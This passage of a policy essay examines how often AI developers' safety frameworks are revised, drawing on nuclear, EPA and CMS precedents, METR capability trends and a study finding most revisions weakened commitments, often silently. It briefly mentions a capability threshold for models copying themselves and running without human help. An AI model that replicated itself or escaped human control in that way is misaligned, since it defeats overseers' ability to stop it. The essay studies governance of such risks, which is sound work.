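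CMS estimated that the longer interval would save $70 million a year across 56,983 providers, or about $1,230 each, though it warned that its estimates could be substantially too high or too low. The change removes one review every two years, so the estimate implies that a review costs about $2,460. According to the formula, a two-year interval is then cheaper than a one-year interval only if each extra month of average wait adds less than about $17 a month to a provider's costs from unaddressed changes. For a provider with one significant change a year that nobody notices before the review, the limit is about $205 for each month the change goes unaddressed. A wrong telephone number may well cost less than that on average, but an evacuation agreement with a bus company that has closed could cost much more, even if a flood is unlikely.

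Instead of making that calculation, CMS accepted the argument that providers make urgent changes as they arise, so a yearly review often means rereading procedures that are still correct. It said, and repeated in slides explaining the new rule, that providers should update their plans sooner if, for example, staff change or they learn something from an emergency. This advice is much less firm than an offshore operator's 15-day duty.

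CMS had originally proposed a review every two years for all providers. Objectors pointed out that nursing homes have high staff turnover, that their transport companies and other suppliers change, and that residents depend heavily on staff in an emergency. In the formula, turnover raises r and dependence raises h, so both justify a shorter interval. CMS kept the yearly review for nursing homes because their residents are vulnerable. The distinction between nursing homes and other providers is less clear than this suggests, because some of the others also reported high turnover when they opposed a similar change to staff training. CMS still moved their training to every two years, with extra sessions after a significant update to the plan.

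When CMS explained the change, it estimated the savings but not the effect on patients. A comparison of emergencies before and after the rule would be hard to interpret, because the rule took effect in November 2019 and the pandemic began within months.

In an earlier case, EPA's *Oil Pollution Prevention and Response; Non-Transportation-Related Onshore and Offshore Facilities* (2002) lengthened the review interval for spill-prevention plans at oil storage sites from three years to five. These plans cover the measures that keep oil from escaping and are separate from the response plans that some terminals also need. At each review, the owner has to consider whether better technology, already proven in the field, would significantly reduce the likelihood of a spill.

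EPA's main reason was that five years would make it easier to review related plans together. A few objectors feared that sites would neglect maintenance. EPA replied that owners would still have to amend a plan within six months of any change that materially affected the potential for a spill, and that it could require amendments after some spills or an inspection. One commenter thought these rules made a schedule unnecessary. EPA kept one because technology changes enough in five years to justify a review even if nothing else has changed.

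EPA did not estimate how fast the technology was changing, although the effect of a longer interval depends on that rate. If three years had been ideal, moving to five would have raised the total cost in the formula by only 13 per cent. If one year had been ideal, the same move would have raised it from 1.7 to 2.6 times the minimum. EPA expected its 2002 rule to cut paperwork by about 40 per cent, but that figure also covers other changes, such as dropping most petrol stations from the rule. EPA did not try to show that spills would stay as rare under the longer interval, and it could not have shown this in advance.

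### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of AI progress grows much faster than anything at a nursing home or an oil depot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that an AI system should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in June. At that rate, the growth between reviews is:

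| Interval | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold |

A quantity that doubled every ten years, the interval between nuclear safety reviews, would take 30 years to grow eightfold.

The levels behind this trend are uncertain. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. METR (2026) had already explained that results become more sensitive to the method of analysis as models approach the limit of the tasks. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent.

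METR published an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

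The growth rate matters more than the level when choosing an interval, and it also seems to be more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent error in a four-month doubling time would put annual growth between about 6.6-fold and tenfold, which hardly affects the choice between an interval of three months and one of 12. The analyst could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time.

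The same proportional increase in task length can require different gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

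A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. This is plausible because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR's November results also partly support it. But OpenAI's data cover only a few months at one company. If the doubling time on real work were a year, task length would double between annual reviews instead of growing eightfold.

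Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure danger. A model may learn to complete much longer programming jobs without knowing anything more about pathogens. Connecting an unchanged model to a bank's network raises the risk without changing the task length. Danger also depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work.

Growth matters to a safety plan when it uses up room that the plan allowed for. If the plan can cope with an M-fold rise in some dangerous ability, and that ability doubles every D months, the room lasts

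D × log₂ M months.

With a four-month doubling time, a plan with room for eightfold growth lasts 12 months, and one with room for sixteenfold growth lasts only 16. In the eightfold case, a revision that takes six months has to start six months after the last one.

Progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. If significant changes also came twice as often, the formula would shorten a 12-month interval to about eight and a half months.

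### How often companies revise their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 AI developers' frameworks. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Google DeepMind had published four, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. The table compares the actual gaps between versions with the maximum intervals for four frameworks.

| Framework | Versions | Time between versions | Maximum interval for review |
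|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | Almost 13 months between the first two; the last five within 20 weeks | None stated |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | 4 | All four between December 2025 and July 2026 | 1 year, under California law |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2 | More than 19 months since the second, in April 2025 | 1 year |
| xAI's framework | 5 | 10 days, then about six, four and six months | 12 months, under the EU Code |

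The maximum interval seems to have little influence on when AI companies change the text of their safety policies. Anthropic's main policy has no deadline and has changed most often. OpenAI's has stayed the same longest despite a yearly review, which need not lead to changes in the text.

The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much has changed, because a company can publish often and still leave its largest changes for an occasional rewrite. xAI's ten-day revision contained one material change by Zhu's count, and its revision of June 2026 contained 44. Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its policy and five in the next version.

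### The case against frequent revision

A commitment is worth less if it may change before anyone has to keep it. If each revision has a 10 per cent chance of changing a particular commitment, that commitment has a 73 per cent chance of surviving three years unchanged with annual revisions, but only a 28 per cent chance with quarterly ones. Frequent revisions probably change less each time, so the real difference may be smaller. But a company that reopens its whole framework every quarter still has four chances a year to reconsider a promise that has become inconvenient.

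Reviewers also need time. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so repeating it every three months would leave METR's staff about two weeks between examinations. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 55 per cent in 11 weeks, so even continuous examination would produce somewhat outdated findings.

Regulators can also struggle when many operators have to revise at once. Less than five months after the new spill-prevention rule took effect, EPA proposed giving sites another year to amend their plans, because it wanted to prevent many individual requests (*Oil Pollution Prevention and Response; Non-Transportation-Related Onshore and Offshore Facilities*, 2003). If every AI developer had to submit a new framework each quarter, a small regulator might do little more than log them.

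An auditor also needs to know which promises applied when the company acted. If Anthropic's yearly outside review covered most of 2026, the reviewer would have to match the company's conduct to five versions of its policy. That is manageable if each version stays available with a date, but Zhu found that developers had replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of those replacements made material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check its account of what changed.

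These objections apply most strongly to frequent changes to the rules. A company can review its framework every three months without changing the text, which takes staff time but doesn't unsettle any commitment.

### Updating assessments faster than rules

Much of what changes quickly in AI belongs in a risk assessment, such as what the newest model can do, how well the safeguards held up in testing, and how people are using the system. The rules state what the company will do about these things and who decides, and they can stay the same for longer. Under the formula, if facts that matter to the assessment change 12 times as often as facts that matter to the rules, and the costs are the same for both, the best interval for the rules is √12, or about 3.5, times as long. A company that assesses risk every three months would then review its rules about every ten months.

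The EU Code comes close to this arrangement. It requires many reports on the most capable models to be updated at least every six months, and the framework to be assessed yearly. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, also fit, but its policy has changed more often than the arrangement allows for. Those last five versions of the policy appeared in less than six months, the longest gap allowed between two reports.

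The estimates of Anthropic's own speed-up show why the split makes sense. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the company put it at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. The document published with a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's central estimate was 1.9, higher partly because METR included unreleased models. The estimates needed updating within weeks, but the threshold they are compared with, roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, did not. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in the same post, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. She could make that comparison because the definition had not changed since July.

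The arrangement can also fail if a company changes a rule through the assessment, for example by deciding that a large improvement no longer counts as "significantly more capable". Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August report said its models had not reached the threshold for automated research. Readers could dispute that only because the policy defined the threshold separately. Definitions that determine when safeguards apply therefore belong in the document that is revised less often.

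The document that is revised less often also needs a way to change early when an assessment shows that it is wrong. A developer could commit to reviewing the rules within 30 days whenever its assessors can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, or find a serious danger that no threshold covers. Until the review is finished, the developer could apply the stricter reading, so that rules written for last year's models don't allow something just because they fail to mention it.

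## Whether revision strengthens or weakens the plan

In its first frontier safety framework, from February 2025, Microsoft committed to discussing every six months how the framework might need to improve. A year later, it revised the framework to require this discussion only every 12 months. Zhu compared the two texts and found that Microsoft mentioned an adjustment to the "update cadence" in its changelog without indicating whether reviews would become more or less frequent.

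The change may have been reasonable, since the EU Code also provides for an assessment every 12 months. But it shows why rules about timing aren't enough to protect a plan. People who revise a plan can weaken it as well as strengthen it, and may be inclined to weaken it. A company's staff see every day how a safety duty takes time and delays launches, but nobody sees the accident it prevented. Reviewers can therefore favour dropping the duty even if everyone involved is honest.

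### Why a plan should be able to relax

Some revisions should lower the standard. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company later decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't warrant those safeguards. In October 2024 it replaced the requirement with a checkpoint that leads to more testing. If the policy could only become stricter, Anthropic would have had to spend money and staff time on a requirement it considered mistaken.

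In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, makes the fullest case for flexibility. He thinks the earlier policy led Anthropic to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying its models, perhaps instead of making many small improvements to its general security. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will try to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

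A ban on relaxing commitments would also affect which commitments companies make. Suppose a company is considering ten promises, each with an 80 per cent chance of still being sensible in five years. If it can drop those that stop making sense, it has little reason not to make all ten, and on average eight will last. If it has to keep them all, it may make only two or three. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable.

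The law can add to this caution. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Because of these fines, company lawyers will probably prefer to write that the company "may" do something rather than that it "will".

These are good arguments against forbidding relaxation, but they don't help an outsider tell a sensible relaxation from a convenient one. To tell the difference, the outsider first has to know what changed.

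### Counting the changes

Zhu's *Silent Revision* measures how often developers strengthen or weaken their commitments, and how much of this a reader could learn from the developers' own accounts. Zhu traced 710 instances of commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive plan versions, from the seven developers that had published more than one version. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result.

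Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Weakening changes were the majority in nine of the 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as weaker if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70 per cent.

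The 75 per cent does not include the 173 commitments that were entirely new. If each of these counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48 per cent of all material changes. Meta added 57 new commitments in one revision, and excluding Meta raises the share to 55 per cent. None of these figures shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because they give every change the same weight. For example, adding a commitment to publish a report may not make up for dropping one to delay a dangerous release.

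Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's account would know about each change. The study uses a strict and a lenient measure, which treat vague announcements differently. Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog identifies four clearly and omits three. The other three get lines like Microsoft's, which name the subject but not the direction of the change. Under the lenient measure, only the three omissions count as silent, so 30 per cent of the changes are silent. Under the strict measure, the three vague entries count too, so the figure is 60 per cent.

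The real figures are close to these. The eight revisions for which companies published an account contained 392 material changes, including additions. The companies clearly identified 140 of these changes, announced 134 vaguely and left out 118. The strict rate is therefore 64 per cent and the lenient rate 30 per cent. Neither rate includes xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of them. Counting all 88 of its material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71 and 43 per cent.

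| Revision | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
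| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |

Some companies announced important weakenings. Meta stated in its changelog that the consequence of reaching its high-risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI, by contrast, left a weakening out of its 12-item changelog. It had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but the next version of its plan kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

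On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies left out the two kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague about weakenings (37 per cent) than about strengthenings (22 per cent). Zhu does not infer an intent to conceal, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

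Longer accounts did not seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it did not mention at all. For example, it did not mention that Anthropic had removed a commitment to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. For its next revision, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The redline covered all five material changes, while the prose changelog and version history left two of them vague or unmentioned.

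### How far to trust the count

Claude models did the first coding of the changes and all the checks on it, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote two of the three most heavily changed documents in the table. There is no sign that this biased the results, but the coding is worth repeating with human coders or another company's models.

The models agreed well with Zhu about the direction of each change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two models that had not done the first coding scored 0.92. They scored only about 0.6 on whether a company had announced a change clearly, vaguely or not at all, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially uncertain because it fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from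 67 to 64 per cent.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If Zhu counts a whole section as announced whenever the company clearly identifies one change in it, the strict rate falls to 49 per cent. Eight revisions are too few to show reliably which kind of changelog works best. Nobody has made a similar count for nuclear or chemical plans, so we don't know whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

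Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in an assessment for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the main analysis, so the findings on weakening concern only those two companies.

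xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models, but the new text says it may do so if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". This makes it harder for anyone outside to check who took a decision, even if the same people still take it.

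Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text, so a weaker document does not prove weaker safety practice. Their findings do not independently support Zhu's, because Zhu used several of the same examples to calibrate the coding. Google DeepMind's next revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, so a company that loosens its framework once may later tighten it.

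Stelling and colleagues present Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining a major change at length, whereas Zhu found that most of the changes were not clearly identified. Both can be right, because Anthropic explained its largest change in detail and said much less about the others.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The largest change was that Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. In its first policy, the company had committed to pausing development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. Semafor describes this commitment as a "binary trigger".

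The pledge had already weakened by 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that if it could not immediately put the next set of safeguards in place, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. GovAI adds that the 2024 version broadened an escape clause. Anthropic could previously loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but now it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

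Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with much the same public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. Anthropic also promised in it to pause training if security was not ready. A reader who checked only the summary would have missed how conditional the commitment had become, although critics were complaining by May 2025, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

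Version 3.0 keeps a commitment to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic would have to match their level of safety before going ahead. The commitment does not apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless.

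Anthropic says it removed the broader pledge because the world might become less safe if only one company paused. It argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. According to Slashdot and Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

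Karnofsky's second reason is more relevant to the design of triggers. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop work, possibly for years, if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

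He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused because of such inconclusive evidence might lose its place in the industry without convincing any government to act.

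The GovAI researchers reply that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have embarrassed the company, and keeping it would have given everyone else a credible warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will attract much less attention. The researchers also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

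Even so, they support the change on balance. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. That argument is persuasive if the company was sure to break its promise, but less so if the promise would have made it hesitate.

If, as Karnofsky argues, severe consequences make staff reluctant to declare that a threshold has been crossed, a company can soften the consequences or let someone else make the finding. Anthropic softened the consequences. Giving the decision to outside assessors instead would have kept the pledge and taken some of the pressure off its staff, although in early 2026 there may not have been an organisation ready to do this.

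Later events partly support both sides. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 and Anthropic postponed its next training run in November, so a leading developer can stop for weeks without waiting for its competitors. But neither company was acting on a pledge like the one Anthropic had dropped, and OpenAI afterwards cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. These pauses were also far shorter than the ones Karnofsky had in mind.

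### A rule that depends on the direction of the change

US nuclear regulation offers a middle way between banning relaxation and leaving it to the company. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), governs changes to a nuclear plant's emergency plan. Under the version the NRC adopted in 2011, the operator may change the plan without approval only if its analysis shows that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the revised plan still meets the NRC's emergency planning standards. The operator must report the change to the NRC, with a summary of the analysis, within 30 days of putting it into effect.

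If the change would make the emergency plan less effective, the operator has to apply for a licence amendment and wait for approval. Under the rule, a plan becomes less effective if the operator is less able to perform an emergency planning function, such as warning the authorities or measuring a release of radiation. The NRC's 2026 rewrite of its emergency planning rules may change these details.

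Suppose a plan says that extra staff will reach the plant within 60 minutes of an alarm. The operator could replace its pagers with a phone system that is at least as fast without asking permission, as long as it records its reasoning. It would normally need permission to allow the staff 90 minutes. The rule on changes to the plant itself, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the operator increase some risks by a "minimal" amount without asking, but the emergency planning rule has no such allowance. This prevents the gradual weakening that a series of minimal changes can cause.

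Operators can make improvements quickly under this rule, and the regulator spends its time on the changes most likely to do harm. Operators can still relax the plan when needed if they can justify it. But the operator does the first analysis and can mistake a change that weakens the plan for a neutral one. NRC inspectors can challenge the analysis later, but by then the weaker plan may already be in use.

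### Would it work for AI?

An AI developer would need an outside body to fill the NRC's role. The EU's AI Office receives signatories' updated frameworks but does not approve them. Anthropic's board must approve every change to the company's policy, and Slashdot reports that it approved version 3.0 unanimously, so internal approval is not much of an obstacle to a change that a company's leaders want. The outside body would also need enough staff to review such changes, since version 3.0 alone contained 56 weakenings by Zhu's count.

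Judging whether a revision makes a plan more or less effective is harder, though some requirements are easy to check. A nuclear plant must be able to warn state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and an inspector can time this in a drill. Some AI commitments are almost as easy to judge. Holding discussions yearly instead of every six months is plainly a reduction, and so is making outside access discretionary.

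Changes to thresholds are harder to judge. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of automated research partly by an example, AI progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. It later removed the number and referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Both Zhu and Stelling et al. treat this as a weakening because the new wording is less precise. But the threshold's effect now depends on who interprets it, and a cautious company could decide that a 50 per cent acceleration was substantial and act earlier than before.

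Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge would be even harder to judge. The change clearly weakened what Anthropic promised about its own models, but Anthropic argued that it would reduce the total danger from AI. An official who judged the change by total danger would have to predict how competitors would respond to a pause. Nuclear emergency plans don't raise this problem, because an operator can't justify warning its neighbours more slowly by arguing that another plant is even slower.

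The approving body could avoid this problem by judging only whether a change strengthens or weakens the text. Any change that narrowed a duty or made it optional would need approval, and the company could then present its arguments about competitors. The high agreement among Zhu's coders suggests that people could usually agree on the direction of a change, though not on whether it was wise.

The NRC's planning standards set a minimum for nuclear plans, so an operator can't escape the rule by writing a modest plan. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own initial commitments, so a rule that made plans difficult to weaken would reward those that had promised least. The nuclear approach would therefore work much better for AI after legislators had set some minimum commitments.

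### Listing every change

Zhu's less demanding proposal would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Existing duties to justify changes or publish a changelog don't require this, and a company can satisfy them with one line about a whole group of commitments. There is no sign yet that SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before it took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five after, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

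A list needs no approving body or measure of effectiveness. The EU's AI Office already holds successive versions of the signatories' plans, so it could check their lists. A redline alone, which Zhu says would satisfy the duty, seems insufficient because it does not separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether they strengthen or weaken the plan. Readers of Anthropic's redlined revision could see all five material changes, but the company did not say in anything it published whether two of them strengthened or weakened its plan. A redline and a short list together would be better than either alone.

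Listing a weakening lets employees, customers and officials object, but usually only after the new text is in force, and it does not prevent the weakening, as Meta's openly announced change shows. A developer could get closer to the nuclear rule by letting strengthenings apply at once and publishing weakenings 60 days before they take effect. The old text would still govern any model already in testing, so the company could not rewrite a commitment because it was blocking a launch. The developer would need an urgent exception for a requirement that turned out to be dangerous in itself, and an outside assessor would check afterwards that the urgency was real.

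To avoid discouraging ambitious promises, the same developer could label some commitments as trials and give each an end date when it first makes them. Letting a trial lapse on that date would not count as a weakening, but ending it early would.
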